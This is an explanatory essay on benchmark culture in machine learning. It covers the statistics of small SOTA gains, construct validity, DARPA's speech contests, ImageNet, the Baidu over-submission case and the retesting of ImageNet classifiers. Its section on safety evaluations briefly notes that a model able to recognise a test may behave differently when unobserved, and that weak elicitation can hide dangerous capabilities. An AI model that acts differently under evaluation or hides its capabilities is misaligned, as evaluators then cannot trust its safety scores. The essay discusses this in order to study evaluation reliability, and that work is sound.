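# State-of-the-art chasing and benchmark norms in machine learning, and what they do to judgements of AI safety

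## What counts as a result in machine learning

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn tasks from examples, whereas in older methods programmers wrote the rules by hand. Researchers call these programs models and mostly compare them on benchmarks, which are shared tests with a fixed set of items and a rule for scoring the answers. The state of the art (SOTA) is the best published score on a benchmark under stated conditions at a given date. "SOTA-chasing" is a mildly disapproving term for choosing and judging research mainly by whether it raises that score.

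The habit also matters outside the research literature. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic consult test scores when they decide whether a new large language model is safe enough to release. These models learn from very large amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and produce code. It is easier to see how far test scores can be trusted by looking at an ordinary result unrelated to safety.

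### From a task to a leaderboard

Suppose the task is to name the species of bird in a photograph. Researchers collect 60,000 photographs and have experts label each one. A model may learn from 50,000 of them (the training data) in whatever way its makers like. The other 10,000 (the test data) must be kept from the model until the end. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reduces this method to three steps: split the data, allow anything on the training data, and rank the models on the test data.

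The researchers also need a metric, the rule that turns a system's answers into a number. Here it could be accuracy, the share of test photographs for which the model gives the right species. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the error of a model $f$ on $n$ test items as

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ its correct label, and $\ell$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Accuracy is one minus this error. Nobody cares much about those particular 10,000 photographs, though. People want the expected error, the average over every photograph that the same collecting process might have turned up. The measured error is a fair estimate of it if the model is independent of the test photographs, if the photographs are independent draws from one source, and if there are enough of them.

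Then comes the table. It sets the new method beside a baseline, the earlier or simpler method that the new one has to beat:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.7 |
| New method | **84.1** |

Bold type marks the best score, and authors use it to show that they have reached the state of the art. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do machine-learning engineering, still follows this convention and has separate markings for second and third place. Unlike many papers, it also gives confidence intervals.

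If the benchmark is popular, the score of 84.1 goes on a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by score. It stays there until somebody gets 84.3, or until scores get so close to 100% that people lose interest. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which current methods reach about 99.87%. They also borrow Hardt's phrase, the "iron rule" of machine learning, which is that a new algorithm is justified largely by outperforming the state of the art.

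### What 84.1 against 83.7 establishes

Researchers who publish such a table will probably write that their method is state of the art. Qiu (2026) argues in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* that a method can be state of the art only with respect to a dataset, a way of splitting it, a metric, a budget of data and computing, and a date. Qiu proposes a ladder of five claims, each of which needs evidence that the one below it did not. The ladder is one researcher's proposal in a position paper about image processing, but it fits the bird table well.

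The numerical claim is that the submitted answers get the stated score, here 8,410 of 10,000 photographs right. Anyone with the answers and the labels can check this, and people rarely dispute it.

The comparative claim is that the method beats the baseline under matched conditions, and it rests on a gap of 40 photographs. With 10,000 test items, an accuracy near 84% has a 95% margin of about 0.7 points either way, so the two intervals overlap heavily. The overlap doesn't settle the question, because both methods were tested on the same photographs, and the right comparison uses only those that one method got right and the other got wrong. If there are 400 of these and the new method wins 220, its lead of 40 is two standard deviations above what chance would give, which most researchers would accept, though only just. If there are 1,000 and it wins 520, the same lead is unremarkable. The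 table doesn't report how many photographs the methods split on or how many of those the new method won.

Training is also partly random. A number called the seed fixes the model's starting state and the order in which it meets the examples, and two runs that differ only in their seeds can end with different scores. The standard formula for the number of runs that each method needs is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2 (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

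where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs, $\Delta$ is the true gain one hopes to detect, and the two $z$ terms (usually 1.96 and 0.84) set the tolerated rates of false alarms and misses. *What Broke & Why* (2026) works this out for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards and runs vary a lot. With a standard deviation of about 5 points, a 5-point gain needs 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain about 99. By the same formula our 0.4 points would need some 2,450. But if the bird classifiers vary by only 0.2 points from run to run, four seeds would do. So a gain of 0.4 may be solid or worthless depending on a quantity that the table omits.

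Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, observes that recent papers often report gains of one or two points from a single run. Du proposes training both methods several times in matched pairs and accepting a gain only if it also passes a test that randomly flips the signs of the paired differences. With three pairs, this protocol never found a gain of 0.6 to 2 points significant, but three differences allow only eight patterns of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is one in eight, above the usual threshold of one in twenty. I take this as evidence of how little three runs can show, not that the gains were noise. Some leaderboards now report how uncertain their rankings are. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) ranks systems on deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses. It gives the range of places each system could occupy if the test items were resampled, and treats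 the top systems as a band that the data cannot separate.

The next claim up the ladder is the mechanistic one, that the proposed idea caused the gain. Qiu lists other possible causes: the number of parameters, the training schedule, extra processing of the training images, random variation, familiarity with the test set, or tuning effort. Suppose the new bird method adds a module and also trains for twice as long. Testing whether the module helped requires training the baseline for twice as long too. If the baseline then also reaches 84.1, the module did not cause the gain.

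The generalization claim is that the gain survives other relevant tests, such as photographs from another continent or from cheaper cameras. The problem-progress claim is that the method gets better at the real job or improves our understanding of it. An ecologist who counts birds with an automatic camera at dusk may not benefit from a 0.4-point gain on well-lit close-ups. Qiu's example is super-resolution, the task of making a large, sharp picture from a small one. The usual benchmarks take a sharp photograph, shrink it digitally, and have the model restore it. A real camera never has that sharp original, and its lens and sensor lose detail in other ways. A higher score therefore shows that a method is better at undoing digital shrinking, and possibly nothing more.

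Qiu concludes that a leaderboard normally establishes at most the numerical and comparative claims. Our table alone does not securely establish the comparative one. Even a tiny improvement can matter, as Qiu notes, if researchers obtain it reproducibly in a demanding, controlled comparison, but the table's bold figure does not show whether they did.

### Organic and formal evaluation

Most other sciences judge work by what Koch and Peterson (2024) call organic evaluation in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research that draws on 45 interviews. A few reviewers decide whether to publish a paper, and then the field decides over months or years what it was worth, by building on it or ignoring it. Colleagues weigh novelty, robustness, cost and other qualities, with no agreed way to trade them off and nobody in charge.

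Formal evaluation reduces the many values people might judge work by to one or a few numbers. A central body sets the test, and everyone follows a standard procedure. In return, results come quickly and outsiders can understand them, which applied fields need. Koch and Peterson give the example of a microbiologist whose work on a class of bacteria can go through years of slow, qualitative judgement, until it becomes the basis for treating patients. Then people want to know clearly and soon whether the treatment works, so investigators run clinical trials, with an outcome they fix in advance and a protocol that every hospital follows. The narrow measure does less harm there than it might elsewhere, because the recorded outcome, such as whether the patient recovered, is often close to what everybody wanted.

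Formal evaluation came into AI from a funder, the US defence research agency DARPA, which planned its speech recognition contests from 1985. Koch and Peterson find it striking how far the practice then spread. Applied sciences usually draw on a basic science in which researchers still settle questions through informal debate. In AI, benchmarks came to serve both purposes, so funders used scores to see where their money went and researchers used the same scores to decide which ideas deserved attention. By Koch and Peterson's account, a SOTA result became necessary, though not sufficient, for getting into the main conferences.

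Koch and Peterson do not think adopting benchmarks was simply a mistake. Early AI had rival schools that could not settle their disputes, and benchmarks gave them a way to. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* argues that anyone who accepts that progress in AI is real must also accept that benchmarks have, in some sense, worked. But Koch and Peterson think benchmarks also make research conservative. When a significant result means a new best score, the safest career move is to make a small change to the current best system.

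### Construct validity and Goodhart's law

All of this assumes that the score is related to what people want to know. Psychologists cannot observe a trait like intelligence directly, so they ask how well a test measures the property it is named after, which they call its construct validity. Construct validity is a small problem for the bird benchmark, at least if one reads it as a test of naming birds in photographs like these, and a larger one for a benchmark of "reasoning".

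For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences. Their worked example is GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. The property it measures is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. The reviewers judge GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but it is a problem to read the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

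Their figures for the whole set are not encouraging:

- 78.2% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers counted 47.8% of those definitions as contested. That leaves about four papers in ten with a definition that most people would accept.
- 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared models.
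- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

Two reviewers read each of 46 papers independently and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the percentages are approximate. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish themselves without peer review. Neither limitation easily explains the 16%, but the finding about definitions matters more for safety. Bean and colleagues single out benchmarks of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend, as often relying on contested concepts such as "harmlessness".

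Reading papers can show only whether authors argued for validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests of the same property rank the models in the same order. Tests of safety properties such as bias and refusal often did not, and some correlations were near zero or negative. In a subset of tests, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement may mean that "bias" has several aspects that need not vary together, rather than that the tests are bad. Either explanation is a problem for anyone who has to rely on a single score from a single test.

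Even a valid test can lose its validity through use. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975, holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. In the bird table, suppose the researchers try twenty variants of the baseline, none of them truly any better, and each one's score varies around 83.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The best of the twenty will score about 84.1 on average, even though no one has cheated. If the gain came from lucky seeds, it will disappear in fresh runs. If the chosen variant happens to suit the quirks of those 10,000 photographs, the gain will persist in fresh runs and disappear only on fresh photographs. Bean and colleagues describe the same process across a whole field, as methods that suit a popular benchmark survive and others drop out. A test can also lose its validity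 through contamination, a cruder process in which test items or close copies of them end up in the training data.

### Scores that are supposed to reassure

Developers and outside testers use three kinds of test to judge whether a model is safe, and what counts as a good result is not the same for all three.

A safety benchmark is a test whose score people read as a degree of safety, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. A high score is only partly reassuring, since a model that refused everything would get full marks. Researchers therefore also built tests of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, and Desai and colleagues found that models that do better at refusing harmful requests tend to do worse on these tests.

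A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could contribute to severe harm, for instance by helping someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. A low score is reassuring, provided the testers tried hard to get a high one, an effort known in the field as elicitation. A weak prompt or poor tools can make a capable model look harmless. This situation resembles the baseline row in the bird table, because nobody gains by improving the baseline's score.

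An alignment evaluation tests how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives users or goes beyond its instructions. Testers usually report how often the bad behaviour occurs, so a lower rate is better. Even if a model misbehaves in none of 50 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% at the usual 95% confidence level, and a widely used model has far more than 50 conversations. The measured rate is also informative only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, which testers cannot assume if it can recognise a test.

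A score needs more support when it is used to decide on a release than when it is used to rank two bird classifiers. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the step from score to decision as an inference with its own conditions: the rule for acting on the score has to reflect the real stakes, treat the affected groups fairly, and not damage the wider system. If a 0.4-point gain turns out to be noise, other researchers lose some time. If a reassuring safety score turns out to come from noise, poor elicitation, or a test of something else, a dangerous model may be released for general use. Most of the people who produce and read these scores were trained in a field that rewarded raising scores, which raises the question of how that training affects their judgements about whether a model is safe.

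## DARPA's speech recognition contests from 1985

In 1969 John Pierce published a letter in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, "Whither Speech Recognition?", criticising efforts to build machines that turn speech into text. Pierce was a research executive at Bell Labs who had supervised the invention of the transistor, so his opinion mattered to funders. His abstract, reproduced in slides from IEEE (2021), acknowledged that the field had glamour and money but called its results "less glamorous". He also gave a scientific reason for doubt, quoting the psychologist William James, who held that memory supplies much of what we think we hear when someone speaks. If James was right, a machine that analyses only the sound lacks much of what a human listener relies on.

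Pierce was ruder about the researchers, referring to "untrustworthy engineers" and "mad inventors" (quoted in *State-of-the-Art*, Campolo's 2025 commentary on benchmarking). He also compared the field's attraction for funders to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. According to Koch and Peterson, his criticism largely stopped funding for computational work on language from 1970 to 1986, apart from one more attempt at speech recognition in the early 1970s.

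DARPA, which had paid for much of AI research since the early 1960s, was badly placed to answer him. According to a DARPA-commissioned history cited by Koch and Peterson, the agency's programme managers lacked the expertise to assess the work they funded. The researchers kept a "code of silence" and avoided embarrassing one another in front of a manager. So managers watched for nervousness and noted which speakers held the audience and which rambled. A confident speaker with a bad system could therefore do well.

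### An earlier shared dataset

Researchers in a neighbouring field, also at Bell Labs, had already found a better way to check claims. Around 1960 several US laboratories were working on machines that read hand-printed characters, and each had tested its method only on its own data. Highleyman and Kamentsky of Bell Labs asked 50 people to write out the 26 letters and ten digits, put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards, and repeated other people's methods on them. Bledsoe and Browning had reported that their method read 78.4% of characters correctly, but it read 19.6% correctly on the Bell Labs cards (Orr and Kang, 2024, *AI as a Sport*).

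Guessing would get under 3%, so the method worked to some extent. The gap also doesn't prove that the original figure was false, since different people wrote the new characters, which may have been harder to read. But until both figures existed, nobody outside Bledsoe and Browning's laboratory could tell how much of the 78.4% came from the method and how much from the data.

Bledsoe later ran his method on the same cards, training it on the characters of 40 writers and testing it on those of the other ten. Orr and Kang think this is probably the first documented split between training and test data. Highleyman offered to mail copies of the data to anyone who paid for reproduction and postage. He called the set an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard" and thought a formal standard should be more complete, but researchers adopted his set anyway.

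### How the common task framework worked

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed that laboratories compete for the highest score on data they had not seen before. People later called this the common task framework or, less kindly, "bake-offs".

DARPA first set entrants the task of transcribing sentences about managing naval resources, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. BBN, a Massachusetts company that also competed, wrote the sentences, and Texas Instruments recorded people reading them aloud. About half of the recordings were for training and the rest for testing.

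The National Bureau of Standards, a government body that later became NIST, chose the test sentences. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) sets out the rules for the opening round. The bureau sent each laboratory 100 recorded sentences, and the laboratories ran their systems on their own machines and reported the results. The rules forbade them to tune a system by running it repeatedly on the test sentences. But they could do repeated runs to show the effects of different grammars, algorithms and so on, and Pallett conceded that such extensive use amounted to training on the test material.

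Another leak in the test was that both laboratories had the full list of sentences from which the bureau drew the test sentences, so only the recordings were new to them. Some of the grammars they used to narrow down the possible word sequences fitted that list, including the test sentences, which people today would call contamination.

Then there was the metric. Scoring software lines up the system's output with the sentence that the speaker read, and counts the words that the system replaced with others ($S$), left out ($D$) or added ($I$). If the sentence has $N$ words, then

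$$\text{word error} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

A system that writes "isn't" for "is not" makes two errors by this count, one substitution and one deletion. Leaving out "the" counts as much as leaving out the name of a ship, although researchers at BBN pointed out that leaving out "the" usually doesn't change the meaning.

Pallett (1988), in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, reports a subtler flaw that Melvyn Hunt, a researcher in Ottawa, had found by simulation. The scoring software lines up two sentences in the way that gives the lowest total penalty, and one substitution has a smaller penalty than an insertion plus a deletion. When most of the output is wrong, the software therefore counts many insertions and deletions as substitutions. Hunt simulated a very poor system with a true deletion rate of 26.9%, and the software estimated it at 0.16%. For a system that got 96%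 of words right, about the best result of 1987, the estimates were almost exact. The flaw mattered little for the contest, because the aim was to rank the leading systems and it hardly affected them. But it would have misled anyone who wanted to know how many mistakes a bad system made, and of what kind.

The last rule required contestants to share their methods, so that the field would gain what Pierce had called "simple, clear, sure knowledge". Koch and Peterson say the prize was the grant itself. DARPA seems to have been less abrupt about funding in practice, because BBN's contract ran from April 1985 to July 1989, through all the early rounds.

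### Carnegie Mellon against BBN

The two laboratories in the opening round approached speech recognition very differently. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University built its system on explicit knowledge of how people talk. *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of that March's DARPA workshop, describes how the system found words. One component labelled stretches of sound as particular vowels and consonants, and another matched the labels against a network of possible pronunciations, which the team had built with more than 150 rules. One rule covers words like "Columbia", where a speaker may pronounce the "i" as a separate syllable or shorten it to a "y". The designers believed that a good enough transcription of the sounds would identify the words without help from grammar or topic, which is close to what Pierce had doubted.

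BBN's system, BYBLOS, used hidden Markov models. A model of this kind treats each speech sound as a short chain of hidden states. At each instant it stays in its current state or moves to the next with some probability, and each state produces some sounds more often than others. Nobody writes these probabilities down by hand, because the training program estimates them from recordings. Schwartz, Barry and colleagues (1989), in *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition*, BBN's final report to DARPA, stress that people only had to list the words in each recording and did not have to mark where each sound began. To transcribe a new recording $A$, the system searches for the word sequence $W$ with the largest value of

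$$P(A \mid W)\,P(W)$$

where $P(A \mid W)$ is the probability of that sound if someone spoke those words, and $P(W)$ is the probability of the words themselves, which a grammar supplies.

Koch and Peterson report that the hidden Markov model narrowly beat the rule-based systems in 1987, to everyone's surprise, and beat them decisively in 1988, when five more teams took part. In their account, benchmarking settled a dispute that years of argument had not. They credit the 1987 contest to Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, although the March proceedings still list Sears as programme manager.

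The scorer's own notes make the 1987 result look much weaker. BBN's system was speaker-dependent, meaning that it had trained on recordings of the same four people whose speech it then had to transcribe. Carnegie Mellon's was speaker-independent and faced ten people it had never heard, which is a harder job. The two systems also transcribed different sentences, and each laboratory used its own scoring software. A narrow win for BBN under these conditions shows almost nothing about rules and statistics. The foreword to the proceedings calls the March tests a dress rehearsal, which seems a fair description. The bureau then tightened the conditions from round to round:

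| | March 1987 | October 1987 | June 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test sentences | 100 for BBN, a different 100 for Carnegie Mellon | 200 for speaker-dependent systems, 160 for speaker-independent ones, 100 in common | the same 300 for every system |
| Scoring software | each laboratory's own | the bureau's | the bureau's |
| Visitors speaking live to the systems | yes | yes | no |

For June 1988 DARPA researchers also agreed on a standard training set of 72 speakers, from which they excluded everyone in the test.

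### Did statistics beat rules?

The 1988 contest is better evidence, but it was no longer a simple match between rules and statistics. Carnegie Mellon, which had earlier entered a rule-based system, reported results in April for a new system called Sphinx. According to Soniox's *A brief history of speech recognition*, Sphinx also used hidden Markov models, so the laboratory was already working with statistics as well as rules before the June round. That might count in favour of statistics, since these researchers knew the strengths of the rule-based approach as well as anyone.

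BBN's system also used hand-made knowledge. It relied on a phonetic dictionary, and its builders wrote pronunciation rules. Their test of these rules is better evidence about rules and statistics than the contests are. When the rules gave each word about two possible pronunciations on average, the system did worse than with only one. This surprised Schwartz and colleagues, who explained that the Markov models already captured how neighbouring sounds alter each other, and did so more finely than a rule that swaps one sound for another. BBN passed the advice on, as the disclosure rule intended, and Sphinx improved "dramatically" when Carnegie Mellon removed its extra pronunciations. Here the researchers changed one thing and kept the rest of the system fixed, which provides the kind of evidence Qiu asks for before anyone claims to know what caused a gain.

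The scores depended heavily on the grammar. A grammar's perplexity is roughly the number of words it allows at each point in a sentence. Without a grammar, the perplexity of this task was about 1,000. BBN's first grammar, based on the patterns used to create the test corpus, had a perplexity of 10. Kubala, Chow and colleagues (1988), in *Continuous speech recognition results of the BYBLOS system*, report a word error of 1.4% under one of three artificial grammars, after 28 minutes of training speech from each speaker. In October 1987, the best results with a grammar were around 96% of words correct, and the worst without one were around 20%.

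A navy research centre recorded new sentences for the same task, and most of them fitted neither BBN's pattern grammar nor the looser word-pair grammar that the June 1988 contest required. A system restricted to such a grammar cannot correctly transcribe sentences outside it, however accurately it recognises the sounds. BBN responded with a statistical grammar, which allows any word but treats some as much more likely than others.

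The contests support a fairly narrow claim, that probabilistic systems got more words right than the rule-based system on sentences read aloud from a small naval vocabulary. Computing power was part of the reason. Koch and Peterson note that hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, and that linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering" while computers were too slow and recordings too scarce to train them. The result is much weaker evidence against rules in general, because some people wanted to use rules to understand speech as well as transcribe it, and the metric did not measure understanding.

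### What researchers gained and what they gave up

The most obvious gain from the contests was funding. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall that evaluation "was not a thing" when Church was a graduate student in the late 1970s. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, argues that no other sort of programme could have won funding in America in the mid-1980s. Church admires Wayne, but the sceptics whom Orr and Kang quote make his claim plausible. Some government agencies still thought that speech recognition was as impossible as turning water into gasoline, and that measuring results wouldn't change that.

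Researchers also gained a check on their own demonstrations in 1987, when the bureau sent visitors to speak to the systems in person. The systems made more errors with these visitors than with some of the highly experienced speakers the laboratories used for demonstrations. The visits took a lot of effort, though, and the bureau dropped them for the June 1988 evaluation. The part that remained was the easiest to repeat, but it was also further from real use.

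At first many researchers disliked being tested, and one complained that it was like first grade again. Before long, Orr and Kang report, laboratories were testing their own systems every hour on data they had set aside. Some laboratories joined the contests without DARPA money, and *Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program* lists "volunteers" from Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom in the 1993 round. These volunteers would have had little reason to enter if the contests had only been a way for DARPA to check on its contractors, but by then researchers wanted good scores for their own sake.

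In exchange, researchers gave up much of their say over which problems to work on. DARPA chose the problems, and Wayne wrote in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (1991) that the purpose was to provide technology that the Department of Defense needed. As the contests made accuracy the main measure of success, researchers also gradually lost some of the reward for work that explains speech or does the same job with less data. Koch and Peterson point out that simplicity and data efficiency were still valued in journals and learning theory through the 1990s, and that the field narrowed much further once deep learning took over.

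The statistician David Donoho took a much more favourable view in 2017. In a passage Campolo quotes, he concluded that machine learning has succeeded essentially in the fields that applied the common task framework systematically. Koch and Peterson do not really dispute this. They say that AI's most dramatic progress came largely because researchers handed control of the agenda to outsiders, but they object to the downsides. Donoho's observation is weaker evidence for the framework than it looks, because problems with answers that software can check are easy to turn into contests and may also suit machine learning best. And if people recognise success by rising benchmark scores, fields without benchmarks can hardly show any.

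### Campolo's two hypotheses

Campolo's commentary instead asks how benchmarks change researchers' sense of time. It offers two hypotheses and does not test them. The one he calls "normalizing research" is that benchmarks reduce conflict, because a shared score let AI researchers set aside their quarrels over theory and compete on engineering. He compares them with the US Army Corps of Engineers, which, in the historian Theodore Porter's account, adopted cost-benefit analysis only under political pressure. This discipline can then become pleasurable, and Campolo cites the linguist Mark Liberman, who likened repeated training and testing to gambling and called it "addictive". The history of speech recognition after Pierce fits this hypothesis well, from the early distrust to the later hourly tests.

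His other hypothesis, "extrapolation", is that a steady run of small gains leads people to expect more of the same. Researchers aim to beat the current best score rather than reach a final goal. When scores approach the ceiling, researchers build a harder test and the gains resume. As early as October 1987, the DARPA scorers reused sentences that BBN's system had got wrong in March so that the laboratories could demonstrate incremental progress, although nobody finished the analysis.

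By 1995 the expectation had become an explicit forecast. In *Speech recognition technology*, Levinson (1995) introduced two papers which argued that machines' error rate was only about ten times that of people, and that incremental improvements would close the gap. He disagreed, and thought performance was still far from human and the field needed a revolution in its thinking. Falling error rates could not settle the disagreement, because they would have looked the same whether or not the method was going to reach a limit. Hidden Markov models did eventually give way to deep learning, which is some support for Levinson, but most speech researchers switched because deep learning scored better on the shared tests.

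## ImageNet and the deep learning decade

### The dataset and the contest

In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had just joined Princeton, set out to collect photographs of every kind of object people commonly come across. She had noticed that image recognition programs did better when trained on larger and more varied collections, at a time when most researchers in the field used very little data. A mentor told her she had "taken this idea way too far", according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a history that draws on her memoir.

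Li took her categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and kept about 22,000 countable nouns. Candidate pictures were easy to find online, but people had to check them, and Li and her student Jia Deng worked out that this would take Princeton undergraduates more than 18 years. They instead hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and finished in two years. ImageNet had 14 million labelled photographs. When Li submitted it to a conference in 2009, the organisers gave her a poster slot rather than a talk.

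Fei-Fei Li turned ImageNet into a contest to drum up interest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules. Every team trained its system on the same photographs, about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories, and then used it to label a separate set of test photographs. From 2011 the organisers never released the test labels, and a server scored the answers. The usual metric was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the right label was not among the system's five best guesses. Systems were allowed five guesses because a photograph could show several objects but had only one official label.

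The first two years were disappointing. Eleven teams entered in 2010 and only four in 2011, and the error of the winning entry fell by just 2.4 points. Li began to wonder whether she had lost her bet. Then came 2012:

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2 |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7 |
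| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25 |

The figures for 2015 and 2017 come from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which gives a trained human's error rate as about 5%. The organisers retired this part of the contest after 2017.

### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built the 2012 winner, a convolutional neural network known as AlexNet. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of what it receives. In a convolutional layer, the units apply the same small filter at every position in the picture, so a filter that has learned to detect an edge detects it anywhere. Training gradually adjusts the weights, or parameters, to reduce errors on labelled examples. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and took five to six days to train on two gaming graphics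 cards.

The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%. It used the older approach, in which programmers chose which visual features to extract and the system learned only how to sort photographs by them. The winners' paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, compares that 26.2% with 15.3%, and people often quote the comparison, but the 15.3% entry had also learned from additional ImageNet photographs. Without the extra training data, the lead was 9.8 points, still far more than the sampling error, which is about a fifth of a point either way on a test of this size. Unlike the entrants in DARPA's opening speech contest, the ImageNet teams also had the same training data, test photographs and scorer.

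Little about AlexNet's design was new. Koch and Peterson call it nearly identical to a network that Yann LeCun built in 1989, which had about 10,000 parameters. Understanding AI compares it with LeCun's 1998 version, which had 60,000. AlexNet was at least a thousand times larger than either.

Krizhevsky and his co-authors measured how much some parts of their system contributed to the gain. Training a larger network on two graphics cards took 1.2 points off the top-5 error. Normalising the units' outputs took off another 1.2, and changing how the network summarised neighbouring units took off 0.3. That leaves most of the 9.8 points to the basic approach, together with the size of the network, the amount of data and the measures against overfitting (learning the training photographs so closely that performance on new ones suffers). The paper also reports that all the experiments suggested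 the results would improve just by waiting for faster chips and bigger datasets. This was a good forecast, but it doesn't explain why faster chips and more data help.

### Why the result persuaded people

In a prologue to the 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They were interested parties and don't quote the reviews, but their account fits what others remember. Li, for example, thought of neural networks as a "dusty artifact".

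The 2012 result is the strongest case for benchmark competition, because it is hard to see how else a small group with an unpopular idea could have won over its opponents within a year. Peer reviewers could reject a method because it was unfashionable or because nobody could explain it, but the competition ranked entries by score alone. Krizhevsky presented the result to a packed room in Florence in October 2012, and LeCun reportedly stood up and called it "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". Russakovsky and colleagues report that 24 teams entered in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and that the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. By 2014 almost all the teams did.

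Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher interviewed for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), thinks that without benchmarks like ImageNet, deep learning's rise might have taken many more years, and might not have happened even now. The second claim seems too strong. Hinton's group had already trained a speech recognition network on graphics cards in 2009, with results that surprised him, and Koch and Peterson mention parallel trends on other image datasets and in language processing. *Academic competitions* (2023) takes a more moderate view, describing the ImageNet contest as a catalyst and a solid test bed for the new methods rather than what provoked them. A delay of some years without the contest is plausible, though nobody can measure it.

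### Baidu's extra submissions

ImageNet's server accepted only two submissions a week from each team, to keep people from tuning their systems to the test. In June 2015 the organisers reported on the ImageNet website (ImageNet, 2015) that a team from the Chinese search company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The limit would have allowed about 48 submissions in that time. The team made more than 40 of its submissions within five days in March.

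Baidu apologised for what it called a mistake. The organisers said that its result might not be comparable with those of other teams and asked the team not to submit for 12 months, according to SlashGear's *Baidu team banned from AI competition after breaking rules*. Baidu then dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu, who told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was baseless. The offence was requesting too many scores, not falsifying them, and the dismissal of a senior scientist over it shows how seriously the field took the norm by then.

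Luck alone would have made the extra submissions only slightly useful. If a team submitted 200 equally good systems with error rates near 5% and reported the best score, chance would lower the measured error rate by less than 0.2 percentage points on a test of 100,000 photographs or more. The permitted 48 submissions would have produced most of that gain anyway. A team can gain more by using each score to decide what to try next, adjusting a model's settings until they suit the test. Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015) quotes Matthew Zeiler, whose company Clarifai had won in 2013, making this point.

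Most ImageNet papers did not rely on the secret test set. Researchers developed and tested their models on the validation set, a separate 50,000 photographs with public labels and no limit on how often they could be used. If repeated testing on the same images makes the results less reliable, this had been happening across the field for years.

### A second test set

This kind of spoiling is called adaptive overfitting. Test scores go up while performance on fresh photographs stays the same, as with the bird classifier that researchers chose because it suited the quirks of its test photographs.

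Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked for it by building the test again. They gathered new photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site behind much of the original, and from about the same years. They gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same instructions as before, and chose 10,000 photographs. Then they ran models from a decade of research on both tests. These are a few of the results, for top-1 accuracy, where only the first guess counts:

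| Model | Original test (%) | New test (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (2019) reports that existing models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on a new test set built to replicate the original. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress. The models' ranking hardly changed.

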